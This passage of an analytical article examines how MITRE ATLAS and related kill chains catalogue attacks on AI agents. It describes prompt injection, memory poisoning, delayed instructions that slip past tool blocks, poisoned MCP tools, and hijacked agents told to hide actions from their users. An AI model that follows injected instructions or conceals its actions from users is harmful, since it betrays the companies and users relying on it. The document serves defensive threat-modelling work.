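# Extending MITRE ATLAS and other attack catalogues to AI agents: attack stages, manipulated reasoning and movement between agents

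## How attack catalogues work and what is different about agents

An attack catalogue is a maintained list of attackers' goals and methods, with an identifier for each entry so that different security teams can use the same name for the same thing. The best known is ATT&CK, which covers attacks on conventional computer systems. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, started it in 2013 and released it publicly in 2015. MITRE's newer catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), follows the same pattern for attacks on AI systems. Companies now run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email or a database. Attacks on agents do not always fit the categories that MITRE drew up for networks or single models.

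### An intrusion in the catalogue's terms

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) examines, part by part, an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009 the company's incident-response team caught an email to five users about a forthcoming aeronautics conference. The person named as the sender did work for the institute mentioned in the message. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had documented twelve days earlier and would not patch for another week. Anyone who opened the file would have seen a harmless nomination form while a backdoor (a program that lets an outsider in) installed itself and began contacting the attackers' server.

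ATT&CK describes an event like this at four levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, here Initial Access, which means getting into the network. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, in this case phishing. A sub-technique is a narrower variant, here phishing with an attachment sent to chosen people. The procedure is the particular way these attackers did it, which was to send a PDF from a webmail account to five users.

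One procedure can involve several techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an attacker who uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into the process that holds login secrets and read passwords from its memory. An analyst would file that procedure under PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping.

Attackers can change some levels more easily than others. The day after the first email, Lockheed Martin's team caught another with a new subject, recipients and attachment, sent through a different internet address. The attacker had changed several details of the procedure but used the same technique.

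### Chains and matrices

Hutchins and his co-authors used the case to argue for viewing an intrusion as a kill chain, a sequence of stages that each give the defender a chance to stop the attack. The term comes from American military targeting doctrine, and their version has seven stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What analysts found in the email of 3 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | A decoy form copied exactly from the institute's website |
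| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into one file | A PDF with an encrypted backdoor installer inside |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target | An email from a webmail account |
| Exploitation | Triggers the hidden code | Code aimed at the Acrobat flaw |
| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the machine in order to stay there | Program files destined for the Internet Explorer folder |
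| Command and control | Opens a channel to a server outside | Regular signals sent as ordinary web requests |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | Nothing, because the defenders had already stopped the attempt |

An attacker has to get through every stage in order, so one working defence at any stage is enough to defeat the attempt. A third email, on 23 March, illustrates this. It carried a PowerPoint file with an exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had seen before, so no defence aimed at the flaw itself could have helped. But the attackers had connected through the same internet address as on 4 March and used an identical backdoor, and the team blocked the email on delivery. Hutchins and colleagues conclude from this that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. Three attempts that the company's own team selected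 and reported are weak evidence for such a broad claim. It seems safe to say, more narrowly, that attackers reuse addresses and tools, and that a defender who knows all the stages has more places to notice an attack.

ATT&CK has no such sequence. Its tactics are the columns of a matrix, each listing its techniques. MITRE describes the tactics as unordered because an attacker's goals change during an operation and one intrusion need not include every tactic. The current edition for company networks, version 20 of October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The first public release had 9 tactics and 96 techniques. Some tactics resemble stages of the kill chain. Reconnaissance and Command and Control share their names with stages, and Persistence, the attempt to keep a foothold, is close to Installation. Others, such as Discovery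 and Lateral Movement, have no matching stage. MITRE defines Discovery as trying to figure out the environment and Lateral Movement as trying to move through it, and an intruder may well do both several times.

A technique can also appear in more than one column. For example, an attacker can schedule a task on a machine both to stay there and to gain higher permissions. The catalogue's design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), places the catalogue at a middle level of detail. A kill chain describes the general course of an attack but not the individual actions a defender should look for, while a database of software flaws leaves out why and when someone would use a given flaw. Techniques fall between these levels and are close enough to observable behaviour that a defender can tie each one to particular logs and countermeasures.

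Tactics change more slowly than techniques because attackers' goals change more slowly than their methods, but MITRE has still revised its list of tactics. It once counted data collection as part of exfiltration, then separated the two because they happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. In 2019 it added Impact, for attacks that damage data or systems instead of stealing from them. The most recent revision, in April 2026, split the old Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

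### What the catalogues are for

ATT&CK began as a tool for an exercise that MITRE ran from 2010 on a closely monitored section of its own corporate network. One team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. According to Strom and colleagues, the attackers used a list of behaviours to write scenarios, and the defenders used the same list to measure progress. The main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?"

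Security teams still use the catalogues in much this way, for threat modelling, detection engineering and purple-team exercises. Threat modelling is working out who might attack a system, by what routes, and which routes to defend first. A catalogue lists possible routes. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short assessment by the software consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Detection engineering is writing, testing and maintaining rules that detect attacks in telemetry, a system's records of its activity. In a purple-team exercise, a red team of attackers works with a blue team of defenders. The red team runs one technique, the blue team checks whether it saw the attack, and both improve the detection before moving on to the next technique.

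Strom and colleagues warn against using a catalogue as a checklist. Their example is the Windows command that displays a machine's network settings. ATT&CK lists this behaviour because intruders run the command to learn where they are, but support staff also run it all day to fix connections. An alert on every use would produce more alerts than analysts could review, so keeping a record for them to consult later may be enough coverage for this technique. Even that record would miss an intruder who got the same information with another command.

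ATLAS exists because AI systems can fail in ways that have no counterpart on an ordinary network. One of its case studies concerns a tax authority that lost more than 77 million dollars to people who fooled its facial recognition system (MITRE, 2023). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call the conventional models essential but incomplete for AI, so a team protecting an AI system would normally use both ATT&CK and ATLAS. ATT&CK has two releases a year, while ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. ATT&CK draws largely on publicly reported incidents, whereas ATLAS explicitly includes realistic red-team demonstrations alongside real attacks, so an ATLAS entry does not by itself show that any criminal has used the method.

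### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The rest is fairly ordinary software. The developer's instructions set out the agent's job. The context is all the text the model receives at one step: those instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, any emails or documents involved, and the results of earlier steps. Memory is whatever the software stores outside the context and puts back into it later, perhaps weeks later. Tools are functions the software can run for the model, such as sending a message or querying a database, and credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) determine what those tools may access.

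These parts work in a loop. The software assembles the context and passes it to the model, which writes either an answer or a request to use a tool with specific inputs. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool under the agent's credentials and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes the next step. Anything a tool returns, including a stranger's email, becomes part of the text the model uses to work out what to do next.

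Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called an MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, each described in plain language, and the model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call. Agents can also be linked to other agents. In delegation, one agent gives another a task, often along with permissions or credentials. The second agent may have access that the first lacks, which is often the reason for using two.

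### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads for its task. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the indirect kind in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without any access to the system.

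The weakness comes from how developers put a prompt together. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model's computation as *F*(*p* || *d*), where *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the data, and the double bar means that the software joins them into one string, with *d* after *p*. For example, *p* could be an instruction to read a bug report and fix the problems in it, and *d* would be the bug report. Nothing in this operation stops the writer of *d* from including instructions too.

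Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Operating systems can mark a region of memory as writeable or executable but never both, so an attacker may still get data into memory, but the processor will not run it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) presents this rule as the model for separating instructions from data. Databases have an equivalent in parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that nothing a visitor types into a form can become part of it. Language models have no comparable safeguard. A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the tokens so far, and David C points out that it processes the developer's tokens and a stranger's in the same way.

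Developers can still make an attack harder by putting markers around untrusted text, or by training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's and the user's over anything a tool returns. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such markers and labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The resulting separation is only probable, and an attacker can search automatically for wording that gets past it.

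Whether anyone could do better is in dispute. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix of the kind developed for databases. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space, with no enforced separation between them. The claim does not rule out perfect prevention in models built differently. Because it concerns only perfect prevention, it also does not settle how often attacks on a well-defended system would succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves open whether separation is attainable, but adds that even with it, false data could do harm without giving any instruction. For example, an agent that pays invoices could follow only its owner's instructions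 and still copy a fraudster's account number into a payment.

The damage an attacker can do through an agent depends on the agent's tools. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. He advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, and to put limits in software outside the model, where they do not depend on its judgement. He also passes on a simple rule that while a model is reading text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges.

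### A help desk run by three agents

In a hypothetical system built from ordinary parts, a company has three agents run its customer help desk. A mail agent reads email from outside the company and writes the replies. A planning agent decides what each case needs and assigns the tasks. A records agent queries the customer database with credentials that only it has. All three read from and write to a shared memory store, which holds case notes and other information useful for later cases.

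On an ordinary day, the agents handle a billing complaint without any employee's involvement. A customer writes that last month's bill was too high. The mail agent reads the message and puts a summary in the store. The planning agent reads the summary and tells the records agent to look up the customer's charges. The records agent runs the query and stores the result, and the planning agent asks the mail agent to write back with an explanation.

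The older categories fit this system poorly in three ways. The first is that instructions arrive as ordinary text. The 2009 PDF contained hostile code and relied on a flaw with a public reference number, so a scanner could look for the code and Adobe could patch the flaw. ATT&CK defines its Execution tactic as the running of attacker-controlled code. An email can redirect the mail agent without containing any code, and the agent reads it because reading email is its job.

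The agents also act with permissions they legitimately hold. ATT&CK has a technique for the misuse of valid accounts, and Strom and colleagues caution that the use of an account rarely justifies an alert without further context. Usually, though, the intruder has obtained somebody else's login. When the records agent runs a query that an outsider wanted, the account, the software and the database connection are the same ones used to handle the billing complaint.

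Finally, agents trust one another's output. An intruder on a conventional network typically moves from one machine to the next using a stolen password or another software flaw, and either may leave a trace on the second machine. By contrast, the planning agent routinely accepts the mail agent's summaries, and the records agent accepts the planning agent's tasks. A stranger's words can therefore pass from the mail agent to the records agent, reworded at each step, without anyone logging in.

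## What ATLAS records about attacks on agents

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a single machine-readable file. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, and its technique numbers run up to AML.T0115, or T0115 for short. Fourteen of the tactics refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers every way of getting to a model, from knowing its internals to using a product built on it, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning training data. MITRE has added attacks on agents as techniques under tactics that also apply to other AI systems, and has not written a tactic specifically for agents. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough.

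### Growth since September 2025

ATLAS added its first entries written for agents in September 2025, in version 5.0.0. MITRE counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations (recommended countermeasures) and 33 case studies in that version. It developed the agent entries with Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, which matches the number of entries in the July 2026 file with the creation date 30 September 2025. Those entries, numbered from T0080 to T0086, cover poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration, finding out what it can do, and using it to access credentials and data.

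MITRE added the sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, on 27 October 2025. Since version 5.0.0 it has also added 28 techniques that are still in the catalogue, numbered T0087 to T0115 with one gap. Ten of them are older methods that have a counterpart in ATT&CK and also work against companies running AI, such as dumping passwords from an operating system or breaking out of a container. For these ten, MITRE has mostly added a few sentences on what the method means for AI systems.

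Counts for the months in between are less certain. Akto, another security vendor, gives roughly 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025. The creation dates in MITRE's file suggest fewer. Even if that version included all 15 surviving techniques created in October and November, the total would be 81. Cunningham and Dotter report that by May 2026, Secure AI, a project in which MITRE works with outside companies, had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

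*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, October 2026), which compares ways of classifying prompt injection, lists "autonomous AI agent communication", with two sub-techniques, and "AI agent environment reconstruction" among ATLAS's entries. Neither is among the agent techniques in ATLAS's monthly release for July 2026, last changed on 31 July, so MITRE has probably published at least one release with new agent techniques since then. *SoK* gives only the names. The communication entry might cover a company's own agents passing on an attacker's instructions or an attacker's agents coordinating an intrusion, which would call for quite different defences.

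### Platform and maturity labels

Each technique has a number, a name, a description and two kinds of label that help readers judge whether it matters to them. The platform label gives the kind of system concerned: Predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), Generative AI (models that produce text or images), Agentic AI (agents) or Enterprise (the conventional systems around them). A technique can have several platform labels.

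MITRE introduced the maturity label in version 5.0.0 to grade the evidence for a technique. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means someone has shown it on a realistic system, for example in a red-team exercise. Realized means attackers have used it in a real incident. Akto writes that every documented technique "traces to something that actually happened", but this can't be true of techniques that MITRE labels Feasible.

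| Entry | What the attacker does | Created | Maturity in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | Puts lasting instructions or false information into the text an agent works from | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| T0081 Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the files that set up an agent | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| T0082 RAG Credential Harvesting | Finds passwords in documents indexed for an AI system | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
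| T0083 Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads passwords and keys out of an agent's settings | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sends data out through an agent's tools | September 2025 | Realized |
| T0094 Delay Execution of LLM Instructions | Makes an instruction wait for a later event | November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| T0096 AI Service API | Hides commands in traffic to an AI service | December 2025 | Realized |
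| T0098 AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses an agent's tools to search for passwords | November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| T0108 AI Agent | Controls a victim's systems through the victim's own agent | January 2026 | Demonstrated |
| T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Subverts a tool that an agent relies on | March 2026 | Realized |

From T0080 onwards, 21 techniques and sub-techniques have Agentic AI as their only platform. Thirteen are Demonstrated, six are Realized and two are Feasible. The six Realized entries cover stealing or destroying data through an agent's tools, launching the attacker's own agent inside the victim's network, and making and publishing poisoned tools. Entries about changing what an agent remembers or believes are all Demonstrated or Feasible. Of the 14 entries from September 2025, only T0086 was marked Realized ten months later.

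Attackers may also be using the other techniques without being detected, and a company can't report an attack it never notices. Deleted files are easy to notice, but an agent acting on a false memory may look as if it has made an error. Still, a security team that wants to start with what attackers have certainly done should start with the tools.

### Planting an instruction and keeping it there

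An outsider can often get malicious text to an AI system most easily through a channel that the company keeps open to the public. MITRE calls this Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093). Its examples include email, shared documents, service-desk tickets and images that the system converts to text. The text can stay in a mailbox or search index for a long time before an AI system reads it, and then affect several users and tools. Any customer of the three-agent help desk could plant such text by sending a message.

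Context poisoning (T0080) makes the effect last. Its two sub-techniques differ in where the text stays. In Memory (T0080.000), the attacker gets the model to save an instruction or a false fact that the software will bring back in later sessions. Suppose a customer's email to the help desk describes an invented rule that certain refunds need no approval. The mail agent summarises the email in the shared store, and three weeks later the planning agent finds the summary and treats it as company policy. In Thread (T0080.001), the text influences the model only until the conversation ends. This can still be a long time, because newer models accept longer contexts. The text can also affect other people. In MITRE's example of an agent in a Slack channel, one participant's message can change how the agent treats everyone else.

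Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) covers changes to the files that set up an agent, including the developer's instructions, knowledge sources and the settings of connected tools. An attacker who can write to these files doesn't need to manipulate the model. The change outlasts any one agent, affects every agent that shares the configuration, and can switch off the requirement that a person approve risky actions. The two techniques need different repairs, because clearing the help desk's memory store would remove the invented refund rule but leave an altered configuration file unchanged.

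T0094 covers delayed instructions, a technique for getting around one particular defence. Some agents block sensitive tools during any turn of a conversation in which untrusted text is present. The attacker words the instruction to take effect later, perhaps at the user's next request or when a certain keyword appears. If the software has stopped treating the conversation as contaminated by then, the block no longer applies. The obvious fix is to track where text came from for as long as it can influence the model, which is harder than checking one turn at a time.

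ATLAS records little about how attackers word such instructions. Damianakis and Psounis classify injected text by its construction, such as a fake system message, an appeal to authority or an encoding that gets past filters. Among the ATLAS techniques for language models, document retrieval and agents, they find that only three named techniques, including T0094, and a list of strategies for jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety training) describe construction. They classify most of the rest by delivery route, goal or attack stage. Two attacks can therefore share an ATLAS number and still need different text filters.

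### Credentials and data

An attacker who doesn't know what an agent can do may be able to ask it. MITRE's Discover AI Agent Configuration (T0084) covers asking questions such as "What tools do you have access to?" as well as reading the agent's dashboards and files. It has separate sub-techniques for discovering the agent's data sources, its tools, the events that activate it, and its call chains, which are paths in the software from a user's input or a model's output to a function that runs code. The activating events matter most to an attacker with no access, who can trigger an agent that starts work on every incoming email by sending it one.

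Three entries cover credential theft, and they differ in where the credentials are stored. RAG Credential Harvesting (T0082) concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents and gives the model the relevant passages. If an employee once pasted a password into one of those documents, an attacker may be able to retrieve it by asking the right question. Under T0083, the attacker reads the agent's configuration, where developers often keep access keys for convenience although safer storage exists. Under T0098, the attacker uses the agent's tools to search mailboxes, code repositories, shared drives or note-taking programs. At the help desk, stealing a login copied into a searchable case note would come under T0082, and stealing the database key from the records agent's settings would come under T0083. After stealing that key, the attacker may no longer need the agent,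 because the key can give direct access to the database.

In exfiltration through tools (T0086), the attacker gets an agent to include confidential data in the input to a legitimate tool. Any tool that can send or write something can be used this way. For example, the help desk's mail agent could put another customer's account details into an ordinary reply. MITRE also mentions documents, customer records and generated images or video as carriers. Because the tool itself may be sound, a check for malicious software can miss the attack.

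A related technique, LLM Response Rendering (T0077), can leak data even from an agent that has no tools for sending it. The model's answer includes an image hosted on the attacker's server, with private data in the image's address. The user's program fetches the image to display it, which sends the data to the attacker without anyone clicking.

### SesameOp and control through AI services

On 3 November 2025, Microsoft's security blog described SesameOp, a backdoor that let an intruder send commands to a compromised machine through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants. Zenity then helped write up the incident from public research as an ATLAS case study, AML.CS0042. On 24 December, MITRE created the technique AI Service API (T0096), which Zenity says the case inspired.

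Technique T0096 leaves out the particulars of the incident, which are in the case study, and covers any AI service whose normal traffic hides an attacker's commands and often the results as well. A defender can therefore use it for services other than OpenAI's. MITRE labels the entry Realized and cites only Microsoft's post in it, so one documented incident is apparently enough for that label. A defender can infer from the label that the attack has happened at least once, but not how common it is.

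In June 2026 MITRE added a closely related technique, AI Service Web Interface (T0114), in which malware uses a public AI assistant through a browser. The malware prompts the assistant to open a web address that the attacker controls, and the reply contains the next commands. Some assistants can do this for visitors without an account, which leaves the provider no access key to revoke. MITRE labels T0114 Demonstrated and assigns it to the Enterprise platform.

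Neither of these techniques requires the victim to have an agent. AI Agent (T0108), by contrast, covers attacks that use the victim's own agent. The attacker redirects it by prompt injection, and the agent then uses its tools to fetch and carry out further commands. The attacker can keep control by poisoning the agent's context or changing its configuration, and may tell it not to mention any of this to its user. Deploy AI Agent (T0103) covers attackers who bring their own agent into the victim's environment, give it goals and tools, and let it decide how to proceed. MITRE notes that the attacker loses some control this way.

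An investigator can find SesameOp's malware on the machine, but under T0108 there may be no foreign program, only the company's agent running commands it could already run. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, links attack techniques to the digital artifacts they touch, such as files and network connections. Its *AI Agent* page repeats the definition of T0108 but does not yet list any artifacts for it.

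### Poisoned tools and the Postmark case

AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) covers tools that are described as doing something harmless but do something else. These tools include locally installed packages, remote services, MCP servers and "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. MITRE created the entry in March 2026 and split it into three sub-techniques on 31 July, based on which part of the tool is malicious.

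Definition and Instructions (T0110.000) concerns the tool description that the model reads. An attacker can put hidden instructions there, for instance to collect extra data or hide an action from the user. The interface may show people a shorter description than the model receives, so someone approving the tool may never see these instructions. The poisoned tool may not have to run, because agents often load the descriptions of all their tools into one context, where a malicious description can change how the agent uses a different, trustworthy tool. MITRE labels this sub-technique Demonstrated.

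In Implementation (T0110.001), a tool's code does something malicious that its description leaves out. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends each message as asked but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. MITRE labels the sub-technique Realized and cites a report by the security company Koi on a malicious MCP package that posed as a tool for Postmark, an email delivery service. The package, hosted on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, stole the emails that passed through it. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. Removing such a package from the registry does not help people who have already installed it, because their copies keep working.

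In Runtime Response (T0110.002), a tool returns false data, invented error messages or instructions, which may be mixed with correct results so that everything seems to work. MITRE labels this attack Feasible.

The parent technique, T0110, is labelled Realized, like the best-documented of its three parts, implementation poisoning. As MITRE points out, implementation poisoning works without the model following any malicious instruction. In the Postmark case, an ordinary program that sent its email through the same package would have leaked just as much. This makes implementation poisoning the form of tool poisoning closest to conventional malicious software. A reader who looks only at the parent's label could easily conclude that criminals are known to manipulate agents through tool descriptions, which the Postmark case does not show.

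MITRE draws two further boundaries. If a tool works correctly but retrieves malicious text from a database, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099). If an attacker uses a tool package only to deliver ordinary malware, without subverting what the tool does, MITRE prefers to treat it as a malicious package. The boundary with T0099 is hard to apply in practice. Suppose the records agent's query returns a customer note that contains hostile instructions. Someone may have put the note into the database (T0099), or the query tool may have fabricated it (T0110.002). The model receives the same text either way, so an analyst needs to compare the tool's output with the database's contents to tell the cases apart.

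Two more entries describe how attackers get people to adopt poisoned tools. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), the attacker publishes a harmless version, waits for people to adopt it and then issues a malicious update, because companies tend to examine a component more closely when they first choose it. In AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111), the attacker prepares by gradually building up a record of real projects, downloads and favourable ratings. MITRE warns that registries for agent tools may be largely unregulated, and gives the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as one example. MITRE's *February 2026* (2026) also maps OpenClaw's risks to ATLAS.

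### What ATLAS has under lateral movement

In ATLAS, Lateral Movement means that an attacker is trying to move through an AI environment by gaining access to and control of other systems or components. MITRE's examples are mainly systems for building and running models: model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases, notebooks and training pipelines. MITRE adds that agents may be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

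The techniques whose descriptions refer to lateral movement are conventional. The clearest example is Use Alternate Authentication Material (T0091), in which an attacker uses a stolen access token or session cookie instead of a password "in order to move laterally". An intruder can use Process Discovery (T0089) to learn which AI programs are running and where they might go next, and OS Credential Dumping (T0090) to get the credentials they need to go there. MITRE created all three techniques on the same day as the lateral movement tactic, and all three have counterparts in ATT&CK.

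They would describe an intruder who steals the records agent's database token and logs in with it, but not an email that misleads the mail agent, whose summary then misleads the planning agent. The tactic's definition is broad enough to include the email attack, since the planning agent is another component and the attacker gains some control over it. But no technique from T0080 to T0115 is specifically about one agent passing an attacker's instructions to another. The closest ones involve something shared, such as a common configuration file or a conversation that several people use. An older entry, LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061), covers injected text that gets a model to repeat it in its output, where another model may read it. Defenders who want to record agent-to-agent movement with the July file have to combine entries, and two teams could easily choose different combinations.

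### Who contributes the entries

Working with MITRE, Zenity adapted its 14 entries from its own openly published AI Agents Attack Matrix. ATLAS had earlier taken material from the company's matrix of attacks on generative AI. Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, describes a case study that came with that earlier material. In it, an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a supplier's bank details and gets a fraudulent answer because an outsider has injected text, without taking over anyone's account.

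Zenity, which has announced 125 million dollars in funding to secure "the era of autonomous AI", benefits commercially when buyers regard the attacks it studies as standard risks. That is no reason to think the entries are wrong, since MITRE edits them and grades the evidence, and it has left 13 of the 14 at Demonstrated. A bias in selection seems more likely, because vendors tend to investigate attacks on products that their customers use and that their own software can detect. Other attacks may take longer to be added. MITRE also cites Microsoft, Koi, Check Point and Sysdig, all of which sell security products. Few others have the access to investigate such incidents, so MITRE's dependence on vendors is hard to avoid.

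### What a changed number costs

The July file has no T0104. An unsigned wiki page on ATLAS lists "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" as a February 2026 addition, next to Escape to Host (T0105). In July, MITRE created a broader technique, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115), whose sub-technique T0115.002 covers publishing poisoned agent tools. It therefore seems likely that MITRE merged T0104 into T0115.002, but the new entry has no note of an earlier number, and the wiki page includes a warning that its version details come mostly from a vendor.

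Gaps in ATLAS's numbering are not unusual. In September 2025 the numbers already went up to T0086, but the catalogue had only 66 techniques, so at least 21 numbers were vacant. Each change still creates work for users. A detection rule tagged T0104 no longer matches anything in the current file. A company's chart of the techniques it can detect would show one technique disappearing and another appearing, although neither the attacks nor the defences had changed.

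ATT&CK has the same problem at a larger scale. In April 2026, it split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. SCYTHE, a vendor of attack-emulation software, then told customers that every rule, report and coverage map with the old name had to point to one of the new tactics. The July edition of ATLAS still has Defense Evasion and links it to the ATT&CK number TA0005. That number now belongs to Stealth, so the link leads to a narrower category.

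Copies of the catalogue also go out of date. In a copy distributed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, T0000 is "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials", but MITRE now calls it "Search Open Technical Databases". The longer machine identifiers also differ between the two versions, so a program would miss the connection if it matched entries by those identifiers instead of by ATLAS number. Matching by name is unreliable too, because two sub-techniques in the July file are both called "AI Agent Tools". One is about collecting data through an agent's tools, and the other is about publishing malicious tools.

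Monthly releases also leave little time for checking. The entry on using stolen session cookies (T0091.001) cites T0103 for the theft, but T0103 is Deploy AI Agent, and stealing cookies is T0113. The same entry lists Predictive AI as its only platform, although its description mentions chat histories and agent control panels, so anyone filtering the catalogue for agents would miss it. The file's header dates the last change to 27 May 2026, but many entries changed on 31 July. These errors are small and easy to correct. Until MITRE corrects them, a team that loads the file automatically would benefit from checking the entries it depends on and recording the release with each entry number, so that a report citing T0104 still makes sense a year later.

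## Stages of an attack on an agent

ATLAS lists what attackers do but doesn't specify the order, so it doesn't show how an attack gets from a hostile email to a stolen customer record. To describe that order, researchers proposed two kill chains for agents in early 2026. One divides an attack by what the attacker has gained so far, and the other by which part of the agent's decision-making the attacker has corrupted. In February 2026 MITRE instead started with four attacks on one real agent and mapped them to ATLAS.

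### The Promptware Kill Chain

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. Promptware is text, images or audio that manipulate a language model as it runs and make it misuse the permissions of the program around it. They exclude conventional software exploits, even those against AI products, because these don't depend on a prompt. All seven stages of their kill chain could occur in an attack on the three-agent help desk.

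Initial Access starts when the attacker plants the text and ends when the text enters the model's context. If the attacker emails a help desk, this stage ends as soon as the mail agent reads the email, whether or not the model follows the instructions in it.

In the Privilege Escalation stage, the attacker jailbreaks the model. On an ordinary computer, escalating privileges means gaining permission to do more on the system. Here it means getting the model to do things that it can do but that its developers have trained or told it to refuse. For example, the email might get the mail agent to ignore a rule against discussing other customers' accounts. An attacker can skip this stage if the agent would do what they want anyway.

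In the reconnaissance stage of promptware, the injected text gets the model to find and report which files, tools and other agents it can reach. Attackers who already know the product don't need to do this. In Lockheed Martin's chain, reconnaissance comes earlier, when attackers study a target before they approach it.

Persistence means the instructions survive beyond a single run of the model. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the retrieval-dependent form, the text sits in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect whenever the software retrieves it. In the retrieval-independent form, the text gets into the agent's long-term memory, which the software loads into every later conversation. The help desk's shared store could allow either, depending on whether the agents search it for relevant notes or load certain notes every time.

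In Command and Control, the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a source the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the goal after the first injection. This requires persistence and an agent that reads from the internet. Lateral Movement extends the attack to other agents, users, applications or devices, for example when the planning agent acts on the mail agent's corrupted summary. In Actions on Objective, the attacker causes the intended harm, such as stealing data, making fraudulent payments or running their own code on a machine. At the help desk, this could be a reply containing someone else's records.

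### Counting stages in 36 cases

To show that such attacks exist, Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They call the cases "prominent" but give no search method or criteria for inclusion, and they don't report whether a second person checked the coding. Most of the cases are demonstrations by security researchers. One exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to transfer 47,000 dollars.

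The paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in its abstract and at least 15 in its introduction, while its case table adds up to 22. The figure of 15 matches the cases from 2025 and 2026 alone, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The table also has 11 cases with lateral movement, two with command and control, and one with reconnaissance. No case has more than five stages.

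The number of cases with four or more stages depends heavily on what counts as a stage. Of the 17 cases with persistence, nine have the retrieval-dependent form, in which a hostile message often stays where the attacker sent it, so the same email can count as both initial access and persistence. If such messages counted only as initial access, 17 cases would still have four or more stages. Brodt and colleagues also code four cases as lateral movement because the attacker misused an application's permissions, as when a calendar invitation made Google Assistant open the Zoom app on the victim's own device. If those four didn't count as lateral movement either, the number would fall to 14.

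Only one of the paper's 11 cases of lateral movement is coded as "cross-agent". The others include self-copying emails, poisoned code repositories and movement between applications. The paper therefore provides better evidence that injected text can spread through connected software than that attackers move between a company's agents.

Brodt and colleagues also find that attacks have become longer. None of the three cases from 2023 has four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. This is roughly as expected, since products gained memory, tools and access to email, and some stages, such as memory poisoning, depend on these features. But researchers also have more reason to publish an elaborate new attack than another simple one, and three cases are a small baseline. The number of stages is also a poor measure of harm, since the Freysa theft has only three.

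### The Agentic Kill Chain

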